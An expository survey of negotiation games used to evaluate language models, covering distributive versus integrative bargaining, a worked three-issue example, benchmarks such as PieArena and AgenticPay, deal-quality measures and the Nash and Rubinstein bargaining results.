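# Integrative and Distributive Bargaining Games as Tests of Language Models

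## Distributive, compatible and integrative issues in a negotiation game

A negotiation game is a bargaining exercise in which a researcher fixes the payoffs in advance. It has a set of issues to settle, a private table for each party showing what every outcome is worth to it, rules for making offers, and a payoff for each party if the talks fail. Psychologists and business schools have used such games with people for decades. Researchers now give them to language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The model's counterpart may be a different model, a copy of the same one, a scripted program or a person. Because the researcher has both parties' tables, he or she can exactly score the deal they reach and every other deal they could have made.

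Some games only let the parties divide a fixed value, which is called distributive bargaining. Others allow integrative bargaining, in which the parties create more value by trading one issue against another or by noticing that they want the same thing. Richard Walton and Robert McKersie made both terms standard in *A Behavioral Theory of Labor Negotiations* (1965), a study of talks between unions and employers. Mayor's *Remembering Robert McKersie, who reshaped how we understand negotiation* explains that one side's gain in distributive bargaining is necessarily the other's loss, while in integrative bargaining the parties reframe or enlarge the issue so that both can claim a win. The Program on Negotiation's *Robert McKersie* gives an argument over the size of a raise as an example of distributive bargaining. Raiffa's *The Art and Science of Negotiation* (1982) sorts negotiations by the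 number of parties and issues, starting with two parties and a single issue. The number of issues matters because the parties need at least two to make a trade.

### How a language model plays

The model plays by reading and writing text. Its prompt describes the scenario, lists the issues and their options, and gives the model its own payoff table but not the counterpart's. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026), for example, several parties settle five issues with four options each. In one party's table, the best option is worth 44 points on the fourth issue, 26 on the second, and 10 on each of the other three, for a maximum of 100. The prompt also sets a minimum of 62 points. If the party gets either of its two worst options on the fourth issue, worth 3 and 0, it will miss that minimum, because it can score at most 59 even with the best option on every other issue.

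The parties then take turns. A message can contain anything, including questions, arguments, or false statements about the sender's priorities, so the rules have to specify what counts as a binding commitment. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, one party proposes a complete deal each round, and the first proposal that passes is final. In *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark built on business-school exercises, two negotiators exchange free-form messages for up to six rounds. Each then submits the final terms in a fixed format so that a program can check that the two versions match.

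If the rounds run out without a deal, each party gets the failure payoff, which is sometimes zero. In *PieArena*, each party instead falls back on its BATNA ("best alternative to a negotiated agreement"), which might be another job offer or another buyer. The value of that alternative, more plainly called the walk-away value, is the least the party should accept in a deal.

A payoff table settles the structure of a game before anyone writes a message. A conflict described in ordinary prose would look more natural, but it is hard to tell which game it contains. In *Towards the Scalable Evaluation of Cooperativeness in Language Models*, Chan, Riché and Clifton (2023) had crowdworkers and a language model write scenarios to match simple games such as the prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by betraying the other but both lose if both do it. Crowdworkers accepted only 34% of the model's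 prisoner's dilemmas. Judges also wrongly passed as many as 85% of the prisoner's dilemma scenarios that did not fit.

### A worked example

Take two parties, A and B, and three issues, P, Q and C. The parties must set each issue at a whole number from 0 to 10. Writing p, q and c for the levels they choose, the payoffs are:

- A gets 6p + 2q + 2c
- B gets 2(10 − p) + 6(10 − q) + 2c

Each party can walk away with 30.

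P and Q are distributive issues because A gains and B loses whenever p or q goes up. C is a compatible issue because both parties want it at 10, though neither table shows that the other party agrees. In *The Mythical Fixed Pie*, Bazerman (2003) gives an imagined example in which a company wants more staff training to make work flexible, and its employees want more of it to make their jobs secure.

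The game as a whole is integrative because A and B weight the issues differently. A gives P three times the weight of Q, and B does the reverse.

| Deal | p | q | c | A gets | B gets | Joint value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X, the midpoint on every issue | 5 | 5 | 5 | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| X with C moved to 10 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| Z | 10 | 0 | 10 | 80 | 80 | 160 |

Two reasonable people might reach Deal X by meeting in the middle on every issue. It gives both parties the same score, 20 points above their walk-away value, but both could do better. Moving C from 5 to 10 gives each party 10 more points. The parties can then trade steps on P and Q. If B gives up one step on P, B loses 2 points and A gains 6. If A gives up one step on Q in return, A loses 2 and B gains 6. Each swap leaves both parties 4 points better off, so five swaps raise each party's score from 60 to 80. Negotiation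 scholars call this kind of trade logrolling.

Neither party can find deal Z by studying its own table. A knows that it loses little by giving up Q, but has to learn from the conversation that B values Q highly. A also can't detect a problem with deal X from the numbers it can see, since 50 is well above 30.

By contrast, in a game with a single issue, a price t between 0 and 100, the seller gets t and the buyer gets 100 − t. Every deal adds up to 100, however much the parties learn about each other. The total is also fixed across several issues if the parties weight them alike. If A and B had both put a weight of 4 on P and on Q, those two issues would always yield 80 points in total, and the parties could raise their joint score only through C.

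*Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) proposes an even simpler integrative game. Two agents divide two goods of 100 units each. One agent values the first good at 2 per unit and the second at 1, and the other has the reverse values. Splitting both goods in half yields 300 in total, while giving each agent all of the good it values more yields 400. The fair-looking split is deliberately inefficient, because language models are expected to drift towards it unless a protocol steers them away.

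### Cases that strain the distinction

Price bargaining is the textbook distributive game. Because the parties may fail to agree, it isn't strictly zero-sum, though people often call it that. Suppose the buyer and seller in the price game above each have a walk-away value of 30. If they fail to agree, they get 60 in total instead of 100. Both therefore prefer any price between 30 and 70 to no deal, even though the seller wants a higher price and the buyer a lower one.

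The same complication appears in CraigslistBargain, a set of haggling dialogues based on real advertisements that He, Chen and colleagues (2018) collected in *Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues*. They scored price as zero-sum. The seller gets 1 at the listing price, the buyer gets 1 at a private target price, and both get 0 at the midpoint. In training their systems, though, they gave an agent −1 for ending without agreement, which is worse than any price strictly between the target and the listing. One dialogue concerns a ten-year-old television listed at $275, for which the buyer's target was $192. The two settled on $225, or about +0.2 for the buyer and −0.2 for the seller, and the seller also agreed to deliver the set for free. Delivery is a second issue, and perhaps an easy one for a seller with a car, but the payoff function counts only price and so misses side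 offers like this.

Dividing a pile of objects is usually not a distributive problem, even though it looks like one. In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) devised a game in which two parties split a few books, hats and balls. The whole pile is worth 10 points to each party, but they value the individual items differently. In one dialogue printed in the paper, a person valued the book at 3, the hat at 1 and each of three balls at 2, while the trained model on the other side valued the book at 6, the hat at 4 and the balls at nothing. Early on, the person offered to take the book and leave everything else, which would have given the person 3 points and the model 4. They eventually agreed that the person would get the balls and the model would get the book and hat, for 6 and 10 points. The pile hadn't changed, so the gain came entirely from giving each object to the side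 that valued it more.

An issue can be distributive, in the sense that the parties' interests conflict, even if its total value is not constant. In the worked example, each step up on P adds 6 points to A's score and takes 2 from B's, so the joint value rises by 4 even though B is worse off. B has no reason to accept this move on its own, so the parties can gain the 4 points only when A has something to give in return.

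James Sebenius, a negotiation scholar at Harvard Business School, thinks the labels "distributive" and "integrative" cause enough confusion that the field should retire them. According to Indisputably's *Symposium Book Club*, he argues that an issue such as money is neither in itself, because negotiators can link it to something else and both gain. He prefers the terms "creating value" and "claiming value", and holds that the way parties create value affects how they later divide it.

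The first half of this objection is weaker in a game where the tables are fixed and nobody can add an issue, because the tables then determine whether joint gains exist. The second half still applies. Once A discovers that B cares mainly about Q, A can use that knowledge to build deal Z or to work out how hard to push. For example, setting P at 10, Q at 8 and C at 10 gives A 96 points and B 32, just above B's walk-away value. For this reason, Zhu and colleagues record how much value a pair creates separately from how much of it each side takes.

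Most contracts mix these kinds of issues. Bazerman estimates that only a small percentage of negotiations are purely distributive, because business deals involve delivery, service, financing and timing as well as price. Some newer games include the same mix. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026), a hiring manager and a job candidate negotiate matters such as salary, signing bonus, vacation days and start date, and the payoff tables contain distributive and compatible issues along with chances to trade across issues. Each party's payoff is the sum of its payoffs on the individual issues, as in the worked example.

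*From Overload to Convergence* (2026) has a person and an AI negotiate 16 issues with seven options each, which allows about 33 trillion different contracts. Several issues reward trading, some are purely distributive, and some have their best joint outcome between the two ends of the scale. On "Utilities Included", for example, the best joint outcome is the sixth option. A negotiator who has learned to push every issue to one extreme or the other will miss it.

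### What people get wrong

Psychologists studied how people perform in these games long before anyone tested language models on them. Thompson and Hastie (1990) found in *Social perception in negotiation* that most people start a negotiation expecting the other side's interests to be completely opposed to theirs. Many never notice when both sides want the same outcome on an issue, and they agree to one that neither wants.

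Thompson and Hastie distinguished two errors. The fixed-sum error is to assume that the other side has the same priorities, so that there is nothing to trade. In the worked example, A would make this error by assuming that B also cares most about P. The incompatibility error is to assume conflict where the parties want the same thing. A would make it by assuming that B wants C low. Negotiators who avoided one error seemed no less likely to make the other. At the midpoint deal X, each party loses 10 points to the incompatibility error and another 20 to the fixed-sum error.

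Negotiators in those studies did most of their learning within the first few minutes, and those who learned early earned more than those who learned late. In a companion paper, *Judgment tasks and biases in negotiation*, Thompson and Hastie found the fixed-sum assumption in people's numerical estimates, their ratings and what they said when thinking aloud. Many dropped the assumption as they talked. Those who missed or underestimated the room for joint gain did worse.

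Bazerman describes an eight-issue simulation in which Thompson included two compatible issues, on which both sides wanted the same outcome. Even so, 39% of pairs failed to reach that outcome on at least one of them. Negotiators who did reach it often believed they had beaten the other side. Bazerman also reports a 1990 study by Lee Ross and Connie Stillinger that found the same suspicion of the other side in reactions to a single arms-reduction proposal. Of the people told that it came from Gorbachev, 56% thought it dramatically favoured the Soviet Union, while 27% of those who believed it was Reagan's thought it favoured the Soviet side.

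Negotiators have missed compatible issues in many experiments. Thompson and Hrebec (1996), in *Lose-lose agreements in interdependent decision making*, reviewed 32 experiments in which pairs settled for one outcome when another available outcome was better for both. They note that people sometimes do this even when they have realised that their interests agree. Wrong beliefs about the other side therefore cannot be the whole explanation.

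Negotiators seem to miss compatible interests partly because they have a side in the dispute. In *They saw a negotiation*, neutral observers were more likely than the negotiators to spot these interests. Greater involvement made observers who favoured one party less accurate and neutral observers more accurate.

A language model trained on human writing might assume conflict as people do, or it might do as well as a neutral observer because it has no rivalry to distort its judgment. So far the first looks closer to the truth. In *Mind or Message?* (2026), pairs of models missed the compatible issue in 76.6% of their deals. Thompson's 39% comes from a different game and counts something different, so the two figures do not show how much worse the models are than people.

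### From trained dialogue systems to chat models

The first large test with free-form language, *Deal or No Deal?*, came five years before ChatGPT. Lewis and colleagues collected 5,808 dialogues in which pairs of crowdworkers divided books, hats and balls, and both workers scored 0 if they failed to agree. The pairs agreed in 80.1% of dialogues, and 76.9% of those deals were Pareto optimal, meaning that no other division would have helped one side without hurting the other.

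Lewis and colleagues (2017) then trained small neural networks on the dialogues. Their simplest model only imitated what people wrote. When it played against a copy of itself, it reached agreement 87.9% of the time, more often than the people had, but 49.6% of its deals were Pareto optimal. The researchers judged it too ready to compromise.

Two changes made the model a harder bargainer. The first was reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to the scores it earns, in this case while practising against a fixed copy of the imitator. The second was a planning step called rollouts, in which the model drafted ten candidate messages, simulated five ways the rest of the conversation might go after each, and sent the message with the best average score. With both changes, the model scored 8.3 points to the imitator's 4.2. Against people it scored 4.6 to their 4.2, and 82.4% of the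 deals were Pareto optimal, but only 57.2% of the conversations ended in agreement. Many people preferred getting nothing to giving in to a partner that kept repeating the same demand. The model also learned to bluff without being programmed to, asking for items that were worthless to it and later "conceding" them.

Training for points also tended to make the language incoherent. He et al. (2018) addressed this by separating the choice of move from its wording. One component translated each message into a simple act, such as proposing $150, a second chose the next act, and a third put it into words. Their 6,682 CraigslistBargain dialogues also introduced real goods and persuasion, including appeals to sympathy and occasional offers to include a couple of films with the DVD player. This more realistic game had only one scored issue, however.

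Chawla, Ramirez and colleagues (2021) designed *CaSiNo* to combine natural conversation with exact scoring. In its 1,030 dialogues, two campsite neighbours divide three packages each of food, water and firewood. Each person has a random order of priorities, and a package is worth 5, 4 or 3 points depending on its rank. Walking away is worth 5 points in total. If the two people have the same priorities, every full division adds up to 36 points and the game is distributive. As their priorities diverge, the best joint total rises to 39 and then 42, and the game becomes integrative.

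In one printed dialogue, two campers came within one point of the maximum joint score of 42. The first wanted water most and firewood least, and the second wanted food most and water least. The first took three water and one food, for 19 points, and the second took three firewood and two food, for 22. Reaching 42 would have required giving the second camper all the food, which would have made the split 15 to 27. Across the corpus, joint points rose with the room for joint gain (a correlation of 0.425), so the negotiators were finding at least some of the trades. They had watched a training video that advised them to discuss their preferences, which may have helped. Appeals to other people's needs, such as those of cold children, and complaints that a deal was unfair were associated with lower scores for both sides.

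With chat models, researchers no longer had to train a system on the game. Davidson, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Language Model Agency Through Negotiations*, put the rules and a private payoff table into the prompts of models such as GPT-4 and Claude 2 and let them negotiate. Two years later, Zhu and colleagues could start with 326 candidate models. Their screening included a game in which no deal beat both sides' walk-away values, so a model passed only if it reliably refused to agree. They ended with 13 models and more than 25,000 transcripts. For comparison, they also collected 167 sessions in which business students bargained with one another or with a model.

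## Measures of deal quality and fairness

Once a negotiation ends, a program can look up each party's payoff from the deal in the payoff tables. Researchers combine the two payoffs in several ways, and the method they choose can determine which of two models looks like the better negotiator. Two more deals from the worked example show the differences. In deal Y (p = 10, q = 5, c = 10), A gets its way on P and the parties settle on the midpoint for Q. In deal W (p = 10, q = 10, c = 10), A gets its way on both. Each party can still get 30 by walking away.

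| Measure | Deal X | Deal Y | Deal Z | Deal W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoffs to A and B | 50 and 50 | 90 and 50 | 80 and 80 | 100 and 20 |
| Surplus of A and B | 20 and 20 | 60 and 20 | 50 and 50 | 70 and −10 |
| Share of attainable joint value | 62.5% | 87.5% | 100% | 75% |
| Share of attainable joint surplus | 40% | 80% | 100% | 60% |
| Distance to the Pareto frontier | 37.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A's surplus share | 50% | 75% | 50% | undefined |
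| Nash product | 400 | 1,200 | 2,500 | undefined |

### Agreement rate and the walk-away value

The simplest measure is the agreement rate, the number of deals divided by the number of negotiations. Calculating it doesn't require a payoff table, but all four deals above count equally.

*TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had 13 models haggle over a price with a scripted counterpart. In the games where a good deal was possible, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro reached agreement 99.9% of the time and earned 52% of the available surplus, while Claude Opus 4.6 reached agreement 99.3% of the time and earned 69%. A fixed rule that moved 30% of the remaining distance to its own limit with every offer also reached agreement 99.9% of the time, but earned 39%.

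In some games, a party should walk away rather than agree. A party is individually rational if it never accepts a deal worth less than its walk-away value. B would fail this test by accepting Deal W, which gives it 20 points when it could get 30 by leaving.

In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) tested five models as buyers and sellers of 600 listed products. For 200 of these, the seller's minimum price was above the buyer's maximum, so any deal would leave at least one of them worse off than no deal. The agreement rate for these products is therefore an error rate.

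When an acceptable deal existed, each model broke its own limit in fewer than 1% of games. When none existed, the rate depended heavily on the counterpart. With OpenAI's o3 as the buyer, GPT-4.1 sold below its minimum in 11.5% of these games and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 9.5%. GPT-4.1's average across all five buyers was 2.3%. Of the 13 newer models in *TERMS-Bench*, 12 never agreed to a deal when they should have walked away, and the other, Qwen3.6-Plus, did in 0.17% of games, though the scripted counterpart may not push as hard as o3.

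When more than two parties negotiate, a measure of success can accept a deal that leaves one of them below its minimum. *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games* (2026) repeats a six-party exercise by Sahar Abdelnabi and colleagues. One of its measures counts a deal as acceptable if two key parties and at least three of the other four reach their minimums. A stricter measure requires all six to do so. The study also counts "wrong deals", which are proposals that fall below the proposer's own minimum. This count includes errors that don't appear in the final outcome because the other parties rejected the proposal.

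### Payoff over all games and over agreed games

A hard bargainer may get excellent deals but fail to close many others. Suppose one agent plays the worked example ten times as A, reaching deal Y four times and failing six times. A second agent settles every time for 60 points, which is deal X with C moved to 10. If a researcher counts only the games that ended in agreement, the first agent averages 90 points and the second 60. Over all ten games, the first agent's average drops to 54, below the second's, because each failure scores only 30.

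The relation between the two averages is simplest in terms of surplus, since no deal means a surplus of zero:

average surplus over all games = agreement rate × average surplus in agreed games

The first agent gets 0.4 × 60 = 24, and the second gets 1 × 30 = 30.

The top of Zhang and colleagues' ranking also reverses when failed negotiations are counted. When GLM-5.1 reached a deal, it earned 72.1% of the surplus on average, more than any other model, while Claude Opus 4.6 earned 69.9%. But GLM-5.1 reached a deal in only 95.1% of the games where one was possible, and its average over all of those games was 68.6%, compared with 69.4% for Claude. The average over completed deals is useful for studying how a model bargains, but the average over all games is more useful to someone choosing an agent, because the client loses out when the agent misses a possible deal.

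### Joint value, joint surplus and the frontier

The share of attainable joint value is the sum of the two payoffs divided by the largest sum any deal could give. For deal X, this is 100 / 160, or 62.5%. The share of attainable joint surplus is the same ratio after subtracting the two walk-away values from each sum. For deal X, it is (100 − 60) / (160 − 60), or 40%.

Deal X looks better on the first measure because it includes the 60 points A and B had before they started talking. If they never spoke, they would still have 37.5% of the attainable joint value, but none of the joint surplus. Joint surplus is therefore the better measure of what the negotiation achieved. In *PieArena*, Zhu and colleagues call it the "total pie" and divide it by the largest pie the scenario allows.

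Payoff and surplus are sometimes the same measure. *From Chats to Markets* (Liu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) presents AgenticPay, a benchmark in which models negotiate purchases, food deliveries, taxi rides and apartment rentals. The benchmark sets each party's payoff at zero when there is no deal, so any positive payoff is surplus.

A score of 62.5% also needs a baseline. If A and B picked the level of each issue at random, they would average 50 points each, the same as in deal X. Some of those random deals would leave one party below its walk-away value, so the baseline in *Mind or Message?* averages only the deals that both sides would accept.

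Even perfect bargainers may be unable to score 100%. Bergemann and colleagues cite a 1983 paper by Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite, who proved that when a buyer and seller each know only their own limit, no set of trading rules can secure every worthwhile sale while keeping participation voluntary, giving both sides a reason to be truthful, and needing no outside subsidy. Zhang and colleagues use a more attainable benchmark by calculating what the best strategy would earn against their scripted counterpart. Claude Opus 4.6 earned 76% of that amount.

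We can also judge a deal by whether it lies on the Pareto frontier. A yes-or-no test doesn't distinguish deal X from the better version with C moved to 10, because both fail. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) instead measures the distance from each deal to the nearest one on the frontier. On a plot of A's payoff against B's, the straight-line distance from deal X to the nearest efficient deals, which give one party 62 points and the other 86, is 37.9 points. Moving C to 10 cuts the distance to 25.3.

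None of these measures replaces a check on individual rationality. Deal W lies on the frontier and yields more joint surplus than deal X, but B should refuse W because B would do better with no deal.

### Surplus share and the Nash product

A party's surplus share is its surplus divided by the deal's joint surplus. In deal Y, A's share is 60 / 80, or 75%. In a price negotiation, the buyer would pay at most b and the seller would accept at least s. At price t, the buyer's share is (b − t) / (b − s), and the seller gets the rest.

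Surplus share measures how the parties divided the value, but not how much they found. Deals X and Z both split the surplus equally, although Z gives each party two and a half times as much. A worse problem is that ranking deals by how close the split is to 50–50 puts X above Y, even though A gets 40 more points in Y and B gets 50 in both.

Some studies measure only how the payoff is divided, even in games meant to reward cooperation. *The Language of Bargaining* (Sinha, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) includes a game in which two agents swap resources. The researchers class it as integrative, but each agent's payoff is the number of units it ends up with. Swapping units can't change the total, and the two average payoffs add up to 60 in every language the researchers tried. Models traded more units in Hindi, Punjabi and Gujarati than in English, but the payoffs can't show whether the extra trading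 created any value. The study also reports a win rate, which is the proportion of games, excluding draws, in which the first player finished with more. In the worked example, X and Z would both be draws.

The Nash product multiplies the two parties' surpluses, which avoids the problem with equal splits. It is 20 × 20 = 400 for deal X, 60 × 20 = 1,200 for Y and 50 × 50 = 2,500 for Z. When both surpluses are positive, the product rises if one party gains and the other loses nothing. For a given joint surplus, the product is highest when the parties share it equally.

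When one party gains and the other loses, whether the product of their surpluses rises depends on the percentage change in each. If C is moved to 10 in deal X, each party has a surplus of 30 and the product is 900. Moving from there to deal Y doubles A's surplus to 60 and cuts B's by a third to 20, so the product rises to 1,200. B might reasonably object that it lost 10 points so that A could gain 30.

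The product also makes sense only when both parties are at or above their walk-away values. If both were 10 points below, multiplying −10 by −10 would give 100, the same score as if both were 10 points above. Liu and colleagues avoid this by counting any deal that leaves either party below its walk-away value as a failure.

### The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions

The Nash product comes from a proof about what two rational bargainers should expect. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, looked for a rule that picks one deal out of any set of possible deals, and required four things of it:

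- No other possible deal is better for both parties.
- If the situation is symmetrical, the parties get equal surplus.
- If some deals become unavailable but the chosen one remains, the choice stays the same. This is known as independence of irrelevant alternatives.
- Changing the scale of one party's points, for example by doubling them all, makes no difference to the choice.

The only rule that meets all four conditions is to choose the deal with the highest Nash product. The proof begins by rescaling both parties' surpluses so that this deal gives each of them 1. No possible deal can then give the parties a combined surplus of more than 2, because otherwise some mixture of it with the chosen deal would have a product above 1. (Nash allows the parties to mix deals by drawing lots.) The possible deals therefore fit inside a larger, symmetrical set in which the combined surplus still never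 exceeds 2. In that larger set, efficiency and symmetry together require the deal that gives 1 to each party. By independence of irrelevant alternatives, removing the added deals doesn't change the answer.

Roth (1977), in *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem*, showed that replacing the first condition with strict individual rationality gives the same result. Strict individual rationality requires both parties to end up above their walk-away values. A rule that meets this requirement and the other three conditions is therefore also efficient.

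Nash's example is a small integrative game. Bill and Jack barter nine objects that they value differently. In the solution, Bill gives up a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for Jack's pen, toy and knife. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, for a product of 60. If Bill also gave Jack a box, the gains would be closer, at 8 and 6, but the product would fall to 48. Nash regarded the units of the two scales as arbitrary, so Bill's larger number doesn't mean that he did better than Jack.

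Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, derived a different rule by replacing one of Nash's four conditions, independence of irrelevant alternatives, with monotonicity. Roughly, if the set of possible deals expands in one party's favour, that party should not end up worse off. Their rule selects the efficient deal that gives both parties the same fraction of their maximum surplus, where each party's maximum is the most it could get without pushing the other below its walk-away value.

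In the worked example, both rules choose deal Z because the game is symmetrical. Now suppose a company policy fixes Q at 0, the level B wants, and the parties can set P to fractional values. Deal Z is still available, so the Nash solution is still 80 points each. But A's best possible result falls from about 97 points to 80, while B's stays at about 97. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution therefore moves to 70 points for A and 83.3 for B, which gives each party 80% of its largest possible surplus.

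A defender of Nash would reply that A has lost only deals that neither rule would have chosen. The opposing argument is that those deals gave A something to ask for, so losing them weakens its position. The choice between the two rules depends on which argument one accepts, and mathematics can't settle that. The language model studies here build on Nash. Liu and colleagues include the Nash product in their score, and *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* reports how far each deal is from the Nash solution.

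Nash also assumed that the bargainers are equally skilled and fully know each other's preferences. Neither assumption holds when two different models have private payoff tables, so the Nash solution is a standard for judging deals rather than a prediction of what the models will do.

### Composite scores

Benchmarks often fold several measures into one number, so someone has to decide how much each is worth. AgenticPay's main score is a clear example. If the parties reach a valid deal in round t, then

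GlobalScore = 0.99^(t − 1) × (10 + 80Q + 10), where Q = 4 × buyer's share × seller's share

Each share is the party's surplus divided by the largest joint surplus the parties could have reached, so the shares add up to 1 only if the parties reach that maximum. Multiplying by 4 makes Q equal to 1 when they reach it and split it equally. One of the 10s is a bonus for reaching a deal. Liu and colleagues call the other an efficiency bonus, but every valid deal receives it, and the penalty for delay comes from the discount of 1% per round.

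For the worked example in the first round, the formula gives 32.8 for deal X, 58.4 for Y and 100 for Z. The best model that Liu and colleagues tested averaged 42.3.

The weights reflect several judgments that a reader might not share. Two parties should be indifferent between leaving and a deal that gives each exactly their walk-away value, but such a deal scores 20 in the first round, while running out of rounds scores −2.6. A deal that captures the whole joint surplus but gives it all to one side also scores 20, which is less than deal X gets for capturing 40% and splitting it evenly. Delay matters much less. Deal Z would still score 82.6 in the twentieth and last round, well above deal Y in the first.

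These choices can change a ranking when two models are close. GPT-5.4 beats Claude Sonnet 4.6 on GlobalScore by 35.6 to 34.8, but Claude leads on the average Nash product by 0.064 to 0.060, and also on joint surplus and the surplus of the worse-off party. GPT-5.4 leads on GlobalScore because it ran out of time less often, in 3.1% of negotiations compared with Claude's 7.5%. When Liu and colleagues rescored the same contracts assuming diminishing returns from improvements in the non-price terms, Claude overtook Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which led on all the other measures. The gap between these three models and the two open-weight models remained under every change.

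Oh, Aghazada and colleagues (2026), in *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators*, took their weights from people instead. Their benchmark, AgoraBench, has a model buy products in nine market settings, including a monopoly and markets where the parties may deceive each other. The MERIT score adds up three parts:

- Consumer surplus: (buyer's maximum − price paid) / (buyer's maximum − seller's cost)
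- Negotiation power: (seller's first asking price − price paid) / (seller's first asking price − seller's cost)
- Acquisition ratio: how similar the purchased item is to the one the buyer wanted, according to a program that compares their descriptions

To set the weights, Oh and colleagues showed 180 people pairs of negotiation dialogues and asked which was better. The weights that best fitted their choices were 1.01 for consumer surplus, 0.88 for negotiation power and 1.10 for the acquisition ratio. The combined score predicted people's choices better than profit alone, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.80 compared with 0.68 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

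This is good evidence that people care about more than price when they judge a buyer's purchase, but the score doesn't measure surplus or fairness. Suppose a camera cost the seller $400, the seller first asks for $550, and the buyer is willing to pay at most $500. A buyer that pays $500 gains nothing over walking away, but it still scores about 1.4 out of 3 if it gets the camera it wanted. If the seller had first asked for $1,000, the same purchase would score about 1.8, because the buyer would seem to have bargained the price down much further.

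MERIT also leaves out the seller's side. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that their study centres on buyers and leave the seller's objectives to future work. A buyer could therefore score highly either by reaching a deal that is good for both sides or by taking nearly everything.

### Equal surplus when an agent represents one client

Bergemann and colleagues treat a larger share of the surplus as a sign of a more effective agent, but GlobalScore would penalise a buyer's agent for getting 75% of it.

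The case for equal surplus is strongest when the parties have no other basis for dividing what they create. Either can veto the deal, so neither can produce the surplus alone. Nash showed that if the parties can pay each other money and value it in proportion to the amount, his solution gives both the same profit. Equal surplus also suits a company that supplies agents to both buyers and sellers, because it has no reason to want one group of customers to lose consistently to the other.

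Suppose an agent represents only A, has secured deal Y and could still move to deal Z. A would lose 10 points and B would gain 30. An outside observer may well prefer Z, but A hired the agent to look after A's interests and would have good reason to complain. AgenticPay has the same conflict. Its prompts describe the buyer as looking for a good deal and the seller as trying to maximise profit while being reasonable, but the benchmark ranks models mainly by GlobalScore, so a model can lose points by doing what its prompt asks. Liu and colleagues also publish separate buyer and seller scores, which replace Q with one party's share. On that formula, A would score 68 for deal Y and 60 for deal Z.

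Equal surplus also depends on what each party could get elsewhere. If A receives a better outside offer and its walk-away value rises from 30 to 60, the efficient deal with equal surplus changes from 80 points each to 87.5 for A and 57.5 for B. B gets less even though it is no less deserving. Equal surplus may therefore reflect bargaining power realistically, but it is a weak measure of fairness if the alternatives themselves are unfair. An agent in a real negotiation would also have to rely on the walk-away value the other side reports, which the other side has a reason to exaggerate.

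Comparing surpluses also requires a common unit. In *Monotonic Solutions to General Cooperative Games*, Samet and Kalai (1985) study rules that give cooperating players equal compensation, and state that this means comparing utilities between people. *Bridging the gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky bargaining solutions* notes that the equal-surplus rule fails the requirement that a change of scale should not affect which deal is chosen. Doubling every number in B's table, including its walk-away value, would not change B's preferences, but it would move the equal-surplus deal from Z to one that gives A about 87 points and B about 59 on the old scale. The Nash solution would stay at Z. Money provides a common unit in price games, although $100 may matter much more to a tenant than to a landlord.

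These objections apply to equality as a target for each deal, but inefficiency is still a fault. Deal X is a failure by either side's standards, because A and B would both do better with Z. Where price is one of the issues, the client's interest and the joint interest are closer still, because the parties can adjust the price so that both gain from any change in the other terms that increases the joint surplus.

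The reasonable way to judge an agent with one client is by the surplus it earns for that client across all games. The agent should never accept a deal worse than walking away, and the joint surplus should also be reported. Equality is a better measure for a whole market or a provider that serves both sides. Even there, an unequal split may not reflect a difference in skill. When o3 negotiated with a copy of itself in Bergemann and colleagues' price game, the seller always named the first price and took 67.7% of the surplus.

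## Distributive tasks: bargaining over a price

When two parties bargain only over a price, every price between their limits lies on the Pareto frontier, so they can lose value only by failing to agree or by taking too long. In the early 1980s, economists worked out how rational bargainers should divide the surplus and how much of it they should expect to lose, so researchers can compare models with these predictions as well as with one another.

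### Patience and the first offer

In *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, Rubinstein (1982) analysed two players who take turns proposing how to split a pie of size 1. There is no last round, but each player values a slice less the later they get it. Player 1's discount factor is d1, so a slice worth 1 to that player today is worth only d1 one round later. Player 2's factor is d2, and each player knows both.

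The player who receives an offer should accept it if it is worth at least as much as waiting a round and making the next proposal. Let x be the share that player 1 keeps when proposing, and y the share that player 2 keeps when proposing. Each proposer leaves the other just enough to make waiting pointless:

- x = 1 − d2·y
- y = 1 − d1·x

Substituting the second equation into the first gives the first mover's share:

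x = (1 − d2) / (1 − d1·d2)

If both discount factors are 0.9, the first mover gets 0.1 / 0.19, or about 0.526, of the pie. The first mover's advantage grows as the players become less patient, to two thirds when both factors are 0.5, and disappears as both approach 1. A difference in patience matters much more. For example, a first mover with a factor of 0.9 gets 94% of the pie against an opponent with a factor of 0.4, but only 16% if the factors are swapped. In every case the players agree in the first round, since both can foresee the result of further bargaining.

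Rubinstein also solved a version in which each player pays a fixed cost per round. Player 1 takes the whole pie if their cost is lower than player 2's, but keeps only an amount equal to player 2's cost if it is higher. People don't behave quite as Rubinstein's theory predicts. *An Experimental Test of Rubinstein's Bargaining Model* gave players unequal discount factors and found that learning and fairness, as well as rationality, affected the outcome. A model of the players' choices fitted the data once it allowed for a tendency to refuse lopsided offers.

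### Why rational bargainers lose some deals

Unlike Rubinstein's players, most buyers and sellers don't know how much there is to divide, because each knows only their own limit. In *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) studied a seller with one object and a buyer who might want it. Each party's value is drawn independently from a known range, and the ranges overlap. Under these conditions, no voluntary procedure in which each party does best by reporting their value honestly can secure every mutually beneficial sale without an outside subsidy.

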